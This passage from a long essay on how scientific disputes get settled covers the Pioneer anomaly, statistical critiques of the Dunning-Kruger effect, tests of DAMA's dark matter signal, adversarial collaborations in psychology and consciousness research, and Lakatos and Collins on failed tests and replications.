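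The 2012 team listed several other unresolved issues. The spin of both spacecraft slowed for reasons the team had not examined, gas escaping from surface materials might have contributed to the acceleration, and errors in the Doppler data needed further study. The team also suspected that the anomaly's apparent onset early in the flight came from errors in modelling the Sun's heat.

Not everyone accepted the result. According to ten Boom, John Anderson, who had led the original investigation, argued that the new analysis treated the pressure of sunlight incorrectly. Ten Boom himself wanted physicists to keep the question open, objecting that the older tracking data were of lower quality and that the thermal modellers knew the right answer before they set their parameters. Exotic accounts also continued to appear. *Pioneer 10 and 11 Spacecraft Anomalous Acceleration* (2015), for example, considers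 the anomaly in light of an alternative theory of gravity.

The objection that Turyshev's team knew the answer in advance is fair, and their calculation of the thermal force would have been stronger evidence if they hadn't. But they could have matched the anomaly exactly by assuming a convenient change in the spacecraft's paint. They assumed no change and reported a thermal force 20 per cent too small to explain the whole anomaly. Their margin of error still allows an unknown acceleration of perhaps a quarter of the original anomaly, though the Pioneer data no longer give any reason to believe in one.

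### The unskilled and their self-estimates

The physicists could calculate a thermal force from undisputed laws. Psychologists who study self-assessment have no such laws and have argued for more than twenty years about which equations to use for the Dunning-Kruger effect.

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logical reasoning and grammar, then asked them how well they had done. On the logic test, the bottom quarter of students scored on average at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022, *Skill and self-knowledge*). The top quarter rated themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning thought that low performers' lack of skill causes both their errors and their failure to notice them, which psychologists call the dual-burden account.

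The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" can mean the pattern or this explanation of it. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, complain that Dunning himself switches between the two. They agree that the pattern is strong and dispute only the explanation.

### The same graph without a difference in insight

When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in 1886 when he found that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. A straight line through a graph of self-estimates against actual results has the slope

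slope = r × (spread of self-estimates / spread of actual results)

where r is the correlation and the spreads are standard deviations. McIntosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 for percentile ranks. If the self-estimates were 0.7 times as spread out as the actual ranks, the slope would be 0.3. Suppose also that people are generally optimistic and place themselves on average at the 65th percentile. Then:

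self-estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Self-estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 53.75 | +41.25 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61.25 | +23.75 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.75 | +6.25 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76.25 | −11.25 |

This looks much like the Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though the same rule applies to everyone and nobody has worse insight than anyone else. The optimism makes the graph lopsided. If the average self-estimate were 50, the bottom quarter would overrate itself by 26 points and the top quarter would underrate itself by 26.

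The psychologists Krueger (not the Kruger of the original study) and Mueller proposed an explanation of this kind in 2002. Gaze (2023) concludes that the original experiment showed only that most people think they are better than average. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that provides an extreme example. Hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35 per cent right and the top quarter about 55 per cent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. The least knowledgeable seemed to overestimate themselves the most, even though the ratings had no relation to knowledge.

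Luck in the test adds to the pattern. Someone who guesses badly ends up in the bottom group and, for the same reason, appears to have overestimated their score. Researchers can remove this bias by sorting people with one test and measuring their errors on another. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades and found a somewhat smaller pattern, so luck in the test is not the whole explanation. But this finding doesn't count against the calculation in the table, which gives the same result even when the test scores contain no luck.

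Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, built a null model based on the limits of the grading scale. A student who deserves 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty of room to guess too low, and the reverse is true near zero. They modelled each student's prediction as the true grade plus random error, kept within the scale, and compared the model with the predictions of 665 students in Moscow. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the pattern needs no psychological explanation. But that fit depends on random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the standard deviation of the students' actual errors was only about 13. When they estimated the error from individual students, they also got 13, and the resulting curve fitted less well at high grades, where they had few students.

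Both null models show that the familiar graph is weak evidence for poor insight among the unskilled. They don't rule out poor insight, because a real difference in insight could exist alongside regression and optimism.

### Two models of self-assessment

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths wrote both explanations as equations to tell them apart. In their models, people start a test with a prior belief about their ability. As they work, they form an impression of whether each answer is right. After the test, they combine these impressions with the prior belief using Bayes' rule.

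The key parameter is ε, the probability of misjudging whether an answer is right. If p is the probability that someone answers correctly, and one leaves out a correction for lucky guesses, the probability that they think they are right is:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

With an ε of 0.4, a person who gets 80 per cent of the answers right feels right about 56 per cent of the time, and a person who gets 30 per cent right feels right about 46 per cent of the time. Because these impressions hardly differ, a rational person learns little about their own ability from them and relies mostly on their prior belief. As a result, low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves.

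In the first model, ε is the same for everyone. In the second, it falls as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score / maximum score)

Simulations showed that a constant ε and an optimistic prior belief are enough to reproduce the classic pattern, so replicating it again would not have distinguished between the models. The models do predict slightly different curves, mainly for people with very high or very low scores. The usual graphs hide this difference because they show only the averages of four groups, so Jansen and her colleagues needed a large sample and had to analyse each score separately.

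They preregistered two replications of the 1999 experiments, on grammar and logical reasoning, and aimed for 4,000 online participants in each. Everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions, as close to the originals as the team could obtain, and then estimated how many they had got right.

| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
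| Average estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best constant ε | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best varying ε, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Fall in squared error with a varying ε | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The team fitted the parameters to the same answers used to compare the models, so the second model, which has an extra parameter, α, could not fit worse than the first. They corrected for this with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each parameter. In the grammar study, the total squared error fell from 49,592 to 49,073. The improvement in fit is the number of participants times the logarithm of the ratio of these errors, 3,515 × ln(49,592 / 49,073) ≈ 37. The penalty for one more parameter is ln(3,515) ≈ 8, so the varying ε was clearly worth including. The corresponding Bayes factor in its favour was about 10 million for grammar and more than 200 billion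 for logic.

McIntosh and Della Sala replied that the second model fits only slightly better, that the difference matters only at the extremes, and that it disappears when one plots the data by quarters. They are right that the difference is small. In the grammar model, someone who scores 4 out of 20 misjudges 43 per cent of their answers, and someone who scores 16 misjudges 37 per cent. The huge Bayes factor means that this difference is very unlikely to be zero, but it does not measure how much of the pattern the difference produces. The model with a constant ε already explains most of the pattern.

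The parameter also has more than one possible meaning. Jansen and her co-authors found that firmer prior beliefs about ability produce almost the same curves as a higher ε. Low performers may be bad at spotting their errors, or they may notice them but be slow to revise their opinion of themselves. The result supports reduced sensitivity to evidence, which could take either form.

In the Pioneer case, the ordinary force left nothing significant to explain, so a new law of gravity was no longer needed. Here the simpler model left a small, consistent remainder that a difference in insight could explain. Kruger and Dunning's mechanism therefore survived, but as an explanation for much less of the effect than they had claimed.

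### Measuring insight answer by answer

Jansen's team inferred insight from people's estimates of their total score. McIntosh and colleagues measured it more directly in a preregistered 2022 experiment. First, 151 current and former university students did 48 puzzles to establish their skill. They then did another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and finally estimated their overall performance. Those with less skill overestimated themselves more, as in the original study.

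Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But anyone who can't see which answer is correct has little information to base their confidence on, so the team also calculated metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well people use the information they have. It did not rise with performance (correlation −0.13, confidence interval −0.29 to 0.05). Poor performers were less confident than good ones.

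A further analysis estimated how much of the link between low skill and overestimation ran through actual performance and how much through insight and confidence. The path through performance had a strength of −0.69, which is unsurprising because researchers calculate overestimation by subtracting performance from the self-estimate. The combined path through insight and confidence is more informative. It was positive, at 0.15, but should also have been negative if poor insight produced the pattern.

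The experiment supports Jansen and colleagues' claim that low performers are worse at telling their successes from their failures, but not their claim that this makes low performers overrate themselves. But it was much smaller than the online studies, used a different task, and included only people with some university education, so it could have missed a small effect.

Dunning also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Only 3 of the 36 who failed realised it before seeing a video of their performance, but the same numbers would result if nearly everyone assumed they had passed. His most persuasive evidence concerns false beliefs. Some people confidently say that £100 will grow to £200 in 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest, because they think the right method is to add £5 a year. The correct answer is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that overconfidence can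 have psychological causes in such cases.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not ended the dispute. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, published in November 2025, found that autistic participants judged their performance on a reasoning task more accurately than non-autistic participants did. It argues that a statistical artefact would have produced equal errors in both groups. That doesn't follow, because regression to the mean is weaker in a group whose self-estimates correlate more closely with performance. The finding suggests that insight differs between autistic and non-autistic people, but it doesn't show whether insight differs between skilled and unskilled people.

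Many researchers still use the problematic measure. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) defines the overconfidence of AI systems that write code as perceived performance minus actual performance, and treats higher values where actual performance is low as a sign of the effect. A system that gave itself the same rating in every programming language would show this pattern automatically. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (2025) presents the dual burden as an established account. In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a survey of 2,022 people in Germany, about 70 per cent thought they had beaten at least half the population on a quiz about farming, but the paper cautions that such optimism alone does not establish the effect.

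The wording of the question also matters. Hall and Smith had students rate how much they knew about politics in general instead of guessing their score on a test, and the students consistently recognised their lack of expertise, PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports. Hall and Smith suspect that asking people about a test they have just taken prompts them to assume they did better than average.

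In October 2026, McIntosh and colleagues published a test of a popular use of the dual-burden account, the claim that people distrust vaccines because they know little and don't realise it. They asked 537 British adults questions on biology and probability, and how confident they were in each answer. People who were more sceptical about Covid-19 and its vaccines knew somewhat less, but they were also slightly less confident. Confidence rose with knowledge, even after the team adjusted for more knowledgeable people giving more correct answers. Since 93 per cent of the participants had received a Covid vaccine, the study included few committed sceptics and provides little evidence about the most extreme ones.

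## Testing rival explanations against each other

An experiment discriminates between rival explanations when they predict clearly different results. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths compared two models of self-assessment that predicted almost the same curve, so they needed thousands of participants to tell the models apart.

The difference has to be large compared with the measurement error. Suppose one explanation predicts a value of 0 and the other a value of D, the measurement has a standard error of s, and the result lands exactly on one of the two predictions. The Bayes factor in favour of that explanation is then:

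exp(D² / 2s²)

If D is two standard errors, the factor is about 7. If the experimenters halve the standard error, D becomes four standard errors and the factor rises to about 3,000.

Rivals also have to state their predictions before anyone sees the data, because it is easy to reinterpret an explanation afterwards to fit the results. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and write down in advance what each of them predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method and complained in 2003 that scientific disputes without agreed rules were needlessly acrimonious (*Teams of Rivals*, American Scientist, 2025). If one side has published a precise number, the other can test it without cooperation, as physicists did with a claim about dark matter.

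### DAMA's yearly signal

Cosmologists estimate that dark matter makes up about 27 per cent of the energy content of the universe, but nobody knows what it consists of. If it consists of particles, they should fill the galaxy and stream through the Earth as the Sun and its planets move through them. Part of the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second adds to the Sun's speed in early June and subtracts from it in early December, so a detector should register slightly more collisions in June than in December.

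The DAMA collaboration looked for this rhythm under 1,400 metres of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy. Its detectors were crystals of sodium iodide, which give off a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in them. The first experiment used nine crystals and produced a hint of a yearly rhythm in 1997. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, ran from 2003 to 2024 with 25 crystals weighing about 250 kilograms in total. The team fitted the changes in the rate of flashes with a cosine:

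S(t) = Sₘ × cos(2π(t − t₀) / 1 year)

Here t₀ is 2 June and Sₘ is the amplitude. For flashes with energies between 1 and 6 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the amplitude was 10.5 ± 1.1 counts per day per tonne of crystal per keV. A 250-kilogram detector would therefore record 10.5 × 0.25 × 5 ≈ 13 more flashes a day than average in early June and 13 fewer in early December.

*Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) puts the significance of the full signal at 13.7σ, or 13.7 standard errors from zero. All three researchers work on experiments that contradict DAMA, yet they call the modulation in its data unequivocal. The modulation looks like dark matter in other ways too. It appears only when a single crystal flashes, as expected of particles that hardly ever collide with anything, and it vanishes above 6 keV.

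### Why other materials could not settle it

Detectors filled with liquid xenon are now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's, and they have found no dark matter. But to compare them with DAMA, physicists have to assume how fast dark matter particles move and how strongly they interact with xenon, sodium and iodine. Theorists have listed up to 15 basic forms of interaction, so a defender of DAMA could propose a particle that shows up in sodium but not in xenon.

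Other evidence narrowed these options. A Korean experiment, KIMS, used caesium iodide to test whether collisions with iodine could produce the signal, and ruled this out for particles more than about 20 times as heavy as a proton. When DAMA lowered its energy threshold from 2 to 1 keV, its signal rose gently below 2 keV. This was hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of particle, which should have made the signal rise steeply if it was light and fall if it was heavy. DAMA replied that uncertainties about the galaxy's dark matter and about the detector still left room for such a particle. More exotic particles also remained possible, though they needed finely tuned properties to agree with every experiment.

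### The same crystals in Korea and Spain

A second sodium iodide detector makes most of these assumptions unnecessary, because dark matter, whatever it is, should produce the same modulation in the same material anywhere on Earth. COSINE-100 used 61 kilograms of crystals at Yangyang in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023. ANAIS-112 used 112.5 kilograms at Canfranc in Spain from August 2017 to January 2026.

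The COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 crystals are more radioactive than DAMA's, so the teams had to show that they could have detected the signal. In *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025) simulated about 10,000 experiments with a DAMA-sized signal added to the background. On average, their analysis underestimated the signal's amplitude by only about 4 per cent.

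The table gives the amplitudes in counts per day per tonne per keV. Exposure is the mass of the crystals multiplied by the running time.

| Experiment | Exposure in kilogram-years | Amplitude, 1–6 keV | Amplitude, 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 for 1–6 keV; 2,462 for 2–6 keV | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

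DAMA has since published more data, which bring its total to 2,860 kilogram-years according to *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter* (2025).

In the wider energy range, the combined amplitude is 10.0 below DAMA's. The standard error of that difference is √(1.9² + 1.1²) ≈ 2.2, so the two results are about 4.6 standard errors apart. Using unrounded numbers, Carlin and colleagues reported an exclusion of 4.68σ for this range and 3.53σ for the narrower one.

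By the method used earlier for ego depletion, the 1–6 keV result is about 36,000 times as probable with no modulation as with DAMA's amplitude. For 2–6 keV, the factor is about 120. The two ranges share most of their events, so multiplying the factors would be wrong, but even the smaller one is strong evidence.

*Hunting dark matter* (2026) reports that ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 separately exclude DAMA's signal, ANAIS-112 at 4σ and COSINE-100, with an exposure of 358 kilogram-years, at 3σ. Martinez and colleagues attribute COSINE-100's weaker result to a small upward fluctuation early in its data. They estimate that ANAIS-112 had reached a sensitivity of about 5σ by the time it stopped, although its published analysis covers only the first six years.

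### Could the crystals differ?

DAMA has argued that detector effects could explain why other experiments disagree with it. The most important is the quenching factor, the ratio of the light produced by a nucleus struck by a particle to the light produced by an electron with the same energy. DAMA measured 0.30 for sodium in 1996, while the ANAIS team found about 0.20 in its own crystals. If both are right, the same collision with a sodium nucleus appears fainter in ANAIS's detector in Spain than in DAMA's in Italy.

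The correction converts DAMA's energy range into the equivalent range for ANAIS-112. A flash that DAMA records as 2 to 6 keV would come from a sodium nucleus with a true energy of 2/0.30 to 6/0.30, or about 6.7 to 20 keV. In ANAIS-112, the same nucleus would produce a flash of about 1.3 to 4 keV. The team searched that range and again found no modulation, in conflict with DAMA at 4.2σ.

ANAIS-112 cannot repeat this for DAMA's faintest flashes, because a flash of 1 keV in DAMA would register as about 0.67 keV in ANAIS-112, below its threshold. COSINE-100 has lowered its threshold to 0.7 keV, which is almost low enough to detect such flashes. *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2024) also matched the experiment's energy calibration to DAMA's and found no modulation.

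DAMA had proposed another effect, channelling, in which a nucleus travels between the rows of atoms in the crystal and gives off more light than usual. Martinez and colleagues report that later measurements ruled out channelling as the reason for the disagreement. Their review is a partisan source for DAMA's position, but the numbers alone are enough to reject the quenching argument.

### What could still cause the signal

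If dark matter does not make DAMA's count rise every summer, the obvious alternatives are other seasonal effects. More muons (cosmic-ray particles) reach underground laboratories in summer than in winter, and temperature and radon levels can vary too. The DAMA collaboration says it has checked every proposed effect and found none large enough to explain the rise. Even its critics agree that the known candidates are unlikely to produce the right amplitude at the right time each year.

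DAMA's method of analysis could also have produced the signal. DAMA took the average rate over each cycle of roughly a year and subtracted it from the data. If the background falls steadily during a cycle, the remainders are positive at the start and negative at the end. This pattern repeats in each cycle, forming a sawtooth with a period of one year. For cycles that start in early September, the cosine that best fits this sawtooth peaks in early December.

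*An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (2022) tested on real data whether DAMA's analysis method could create a yearly modulation. A DAMA-style analysis of COSINE-100's data produced a significant modulation, and in simulations of DAMA the effect was about as large as the one DAMA reported. But it peaked at nearly the opposite time of year, because radioactive backgrounds decay.

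A rising background would put the peak in June. To match DAMA's amplitude, the background would have to rise each year by π × 10.5 ≈ 33 counts per day per tonne per keV, and nobody has a convincing reason why it should. DAMA could test the idea by publishing its total rate over time, but unlike ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100, it has not released its data.

Physicists have a well-measured signal in one detector but no accepted explanation for it. SABRE, a planned pair of sodium iodide detectors, could test the seasonal explanations. One would be at Gran Sasso and the other in a gold mine in Australia. Dark matter would produce a June peak in both, whereas an effect of summer weather should peak half a year later in Australia.

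### Two psychologists and a mediator

DAMA's critics could test a published amplitude, but Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who study motivation at work, had only conflicting results to start from. Latham's experiments suggested that people work just as hard towards a goal someone assigns them as towards one they helped to set. In Erez's experiments, people who helped to set the goal were more committed and performed better.

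In 1988 Latham and Erez published what was apparently the first adversarial collaboration in psychology, with Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, as mediator. According to a column by Christopher Castille for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, they reviewed each other's studies and then met with Locke to list differences that might explain their conflicting results. Their first list had five. Latham's tasks seemed more important, Erez used group discussions, half of her participants had already set their own goals, and her studies took place in Israel rather than North America. The fifth difference was in the instructions, which neither had described fully in their published methods.

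Latham's experimenters thanked people for coming, explained the task in a friendly way and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters told people only what score to reach and how long they had. Each researcher had therefore compared participation with a different kind of assigned goal, which they later called "tell and sell" (Latham's) and "tell" (Erez's).

This suggested a comparison that could separate the two explanations. If participation itself matters, people with assigned goals should do worse however politely the experimenter presents the goal. If the instructions matter, only people given the curt version should do worse. Latham and Erez each designed two of the four experiments. The other researcher directed them, and research assistants carried them out.

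Erez and Latham concluded that a goal assigned with an explanation and encouragement works as well as one people help to set. Erez gave up the claim that participation itself is needed. Latham gave up the idea that assigning a goal is enough, since his earlier results had depended on how his experimenters assigned it. Most of the other differences between their experiments had little effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance. The authors still disagreed on some points, and each added a commentary. They also disclosed mistakes their experimenters had made.

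Critics were unlikely to find this explanation by reading the papers, which omitted the decisive detail. Opponents who work together can also expose a biased measure. In Times Higher Education, the psychologist Cory Clark describes a study of whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. After a more conservative researcher joined the liberal team, they examined 50 available tests and kept only one because they decided that the usual scales were designed to make conservatives look authoritarian.

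### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate collaboration applied the method to a much larger dispute, over how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect the network with the most phi to lie mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has a central role in this broadcast under the theory.

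Leading proponents of both theories, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for integrated information and Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace, agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. They co-wrote the protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

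*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants watched for a few target pictures among faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and electrical activity through electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients. It tuned its analysis on a third of the sample and tested the predictions on the rest.

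| Question | Integrated information: prediction and result | Global workspace: prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Mainly at the back of the brain. Confirmed | The prefrontal cortex carries both the kind of picture and its orientation. Kind confirmed, orientation mostly not |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. Confirmed at a small share of electrodes | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears. Only the first occurred |
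| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts. Only brief synchrony | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly. Absent on the preregistered measure, present on another |

For the first question, the team trained a program to identify what a person was seeing from recordings of their brain activity. Using electrode data, it distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also use activity at the back of the brain to identify which way a face was turned. Electrode data from the prefrontal cortex gave Bayes factors of 5 to 9 against the presence of this information there. With magnetic recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the program did slightly better than chance, but the signal may have leaked in from elsewhere.

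The worst result for the workspace theory was the missing burst when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The theory's proponents had accepted this prediction in advance, which weakens the possible defense that people hardly notice the disappearance of a picture they don't need to remember, and that no new broadcast should then follow.

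Integrated information theory failed its test on synchrony, which both camps had agreed was critical, but the evidence for this failure is weaker. The Bayes factors from the electrodes ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 in favour of no effect, so some of these data barely distinguished an effect from no effect. In a follow-up analysis, only four patients had electrodes in the right places. The magnetic recordings also favoured no effect, with Bayes factors above 3.

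Integrated information theory passed more of its tests, but counting passes is a poor way to choose between theories. Its proponents had declared the first prediction non-critical, and almost any theory would predict that visual areas contain detailed information about a picture. The second success was only partial, because only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the face was visible, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second.

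The study also tested each theory's claims about brain regions rather than its mathematical core, which nobody can yet test directly. The experiment could distinguish between the two sets of claims, and both turned out to be partly wrong. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that proponents could assign the network to another region and keep the rest of the theory.

### Do opponents change their minds?

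Latham and Erez resolved their dispute, at least on the question they had tested. According to Castille's column, it helped that both were willing to be wrong, neither disliked the other, and both trusted the mediator. The question was also narrow, and the answer was consistent with both researchers' data.

The proponents in Cogitate had more to lose. They co-authored a paper whose abstract says the results substantially challenge key tenets of both theories, which is a real concession. But *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that workspace proponents have since published their own reading of the data. Neither camp has dropped its theory. In February 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) set out plans to test the same two theories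 in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

Koch did concede a 1998 bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, in which he had predicted that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus links his concession to Cogitate's results. Conceding the bet meant admitting that the question was still open, but Koch could do so and still believe that integrated information theory is right.

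The evidence about onlookers is also mixed. The first Cogitate results came out in 2023, and PsyPost calls what followed a low point in a sometimes acrimonious debate. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, although it had done at least as well as its rival. They objected to the theory itself and to its publicity, and the data did little to change their minds. Many onlookers also favour some other theory. A 2024 count found more than 200 theories, so even a clear win for one of the two tested would have left most of the field undecided.

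Dark matter researchers are closer to agreement. *Hunting dark matter* lists DAMA's signal as excluded by ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100, the two experiments built to test it. This is weak evidence that the experiments changed anyone's mind, because the xenon results had already persuaded many physicists. The new experiments mattered most to people who took DAMA's objection to xenon seriously and were waiting for a test in sodium iodide.

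## When a failed test may be explained away, and when an explanation is dropped by mistake

Defenders of a mechanism can nearly always find some excuse for a failed prediction, because the prediction also rests on auxiliary assumptions. Sometimes the excuse is correct, so a community that rejects every excuse will retire true explanations, but it must reject some excuses to retire anything at all. The DAMA team, for example, blamed the failed searches in Spain and South Korea partly on differences between the crystals, and the Spanish team could test that excuse by searching a different range of energies.

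### Repairs that predict something new

In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a repair to a theory by what the repaired theory goes on to predict. He assessed a series of theories, each of which changes an assumption of the previous one to deal with a failed test. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts a fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it fails either condition.

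Lakatos called such a series a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust instead. Newton's laws were a hard core, and the unseen planets that astronomers proposed to save them were part of the belt. The repair for Uranus was progressive because it led to the discovery of Neptune, while the one for Mercury made a new prediction that failed. If astronomers had then declared the unseen planet proposed for Mercury undetectable, the repair would no longer have predicted anything.

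A correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories and common sense don't predict the same result. In ego-depletion research, the finding that longer tasks produce the effect therefore gives little support to the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, because we would expect the same result from ordinary fatigue.

A claim about a single component can be refuted without a better theory to replace it. The iron-rich cells in the pigeon's beak, for example, were not nerve endings, whether or not anyone could propose another magnetic sensor. Lakatos also claimed that nothing refutes a theory until a better one explains its successes and makes new predictions that come true, which is too strict for claims of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Lakatos wanted scientists to keep a degenerating programme just because they had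 no alternative.

His criterion sets no deadline for abandoning a programme, either. It describes only how the programme is doing at the moment. Confirming a new prediction can take any length of time, and a degenerating programme can recover.

Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a "Crisis" in Lakatos' Philosophy*, applies these ideas to failed replications. Defenders often blame a failure on a hidden moderator, an unnoticed difference between the original experiment and the repeat. Rubin thinks Lakatos would allow this. In Rubin's example, someone who believes that being a swan causes whiteness responds to a black swan by adding "except in Australia, where it causes blackness". The revised claim implies that the next Australian swan will be black, which other people can check. Naming a moderator after the failure and never testing it is a degenerating repair.

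### The experimenters' regress

Lakatos's criterion works only if scientists can tell whether a prediction came true. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that in new areas of research they often can't. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 announcement that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

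A good detector registers gravitational waves if they are there, so physicists can't tell whether a detector gives the right result without knowing whether there are waves to detect, which is the very thing in dispute. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress and wrote in 1985 that it continues "ad infinitum" (quoted in Voleti, 2021, *Experimenter's Regress*). Weber's detector found something and his critics' detectors found nothing, so each side could call the other's equipment bad because of its results. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, holds that negative results alone were not enough to discredit Weber's claims. Certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

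The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the critics had sound technical reasons for rejecting Weber's results. When they fed pulses of known energy into the detectors, Weber's method of analysis picked up the pulses less well than theirs did. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another laboratory's, but the two sets of recordings turned out to be about four hours apart. Collins answered that calibration assumes an electrical pulse shakes the bar much as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have rejected this assumption.

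He could have, but he would then have needed to explain why his analysis would miss the pulses and catch the waves. The regress is a serious obstacle only when the disputed result is the only check on competence. Researchers can often find another check, as the dark matter teams did by recovering a simulated signal and Berridge did by raising rats' taste reactions with opioids.

Such checks are easier in some sciences than in others. Spescha (2026) points out in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* that many auxiliary assumptions in a physics laboratory concern equipment, which physicists can test piece by piece as they build the experiment. Social scientists more often have to choose among many ways of collecting and analysing data that seem equally reasonable. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists doing replications and report in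 *Replication after Collins* that doing them forces the psychologists to think about what counts as the same experiment and the same result.

### Do failed replications count for anything?

The psychologist Jason Mitchell (2014) took an extreme position against negative results in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, arguing that failed replications have no scientific value and that journals should not publish null results, even from preregistered studies. Earp and Trafimow (2015) answered this type of argument, without naming him, in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*.

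Mitchell points out that experiments fail for countless mundane reasons. He once analysed a dozen copies of one person's brain scans, thinking they came from different people. He concludes that the most likely explanation for any failed replication is that the replicator made a mistake, and that only a flawless experimenter could learn anything from such a failure.

Earp and Trafimow agree that a single failed replication might be due to a mistake, but as more laboratories fail, it becomes harder to believe that all of them made one. For each failure, they multiply the odds that the original finding is true by what amounts to a Bayes factor, which is the probability of a failure if the finding is true divided by the probability if it is false. The better the replication, the lower this factor is. In their example, an admirer of the original researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour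 of the finding. Ten failures of varying quality, with factors between 0.5 and 0.8, reduce the odds to 0.54 to 1, so the admirer should now think the finding more likely false than true.

By the same method, failed replications would provide no evidence against an effect, as Mitchell concludes, only if replicators ruined every experiment. Suppose they ruin half, and a ruined experiment fails 95 per cent of the time whether or not the effect exists. A sound experiment misses a real effect 10 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, a replication then fails with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525, compared with 0.95 if it is not. Each failure multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.55, so ten failures turn odds of 50 to 1 in favour into more than 7 to 1 against.

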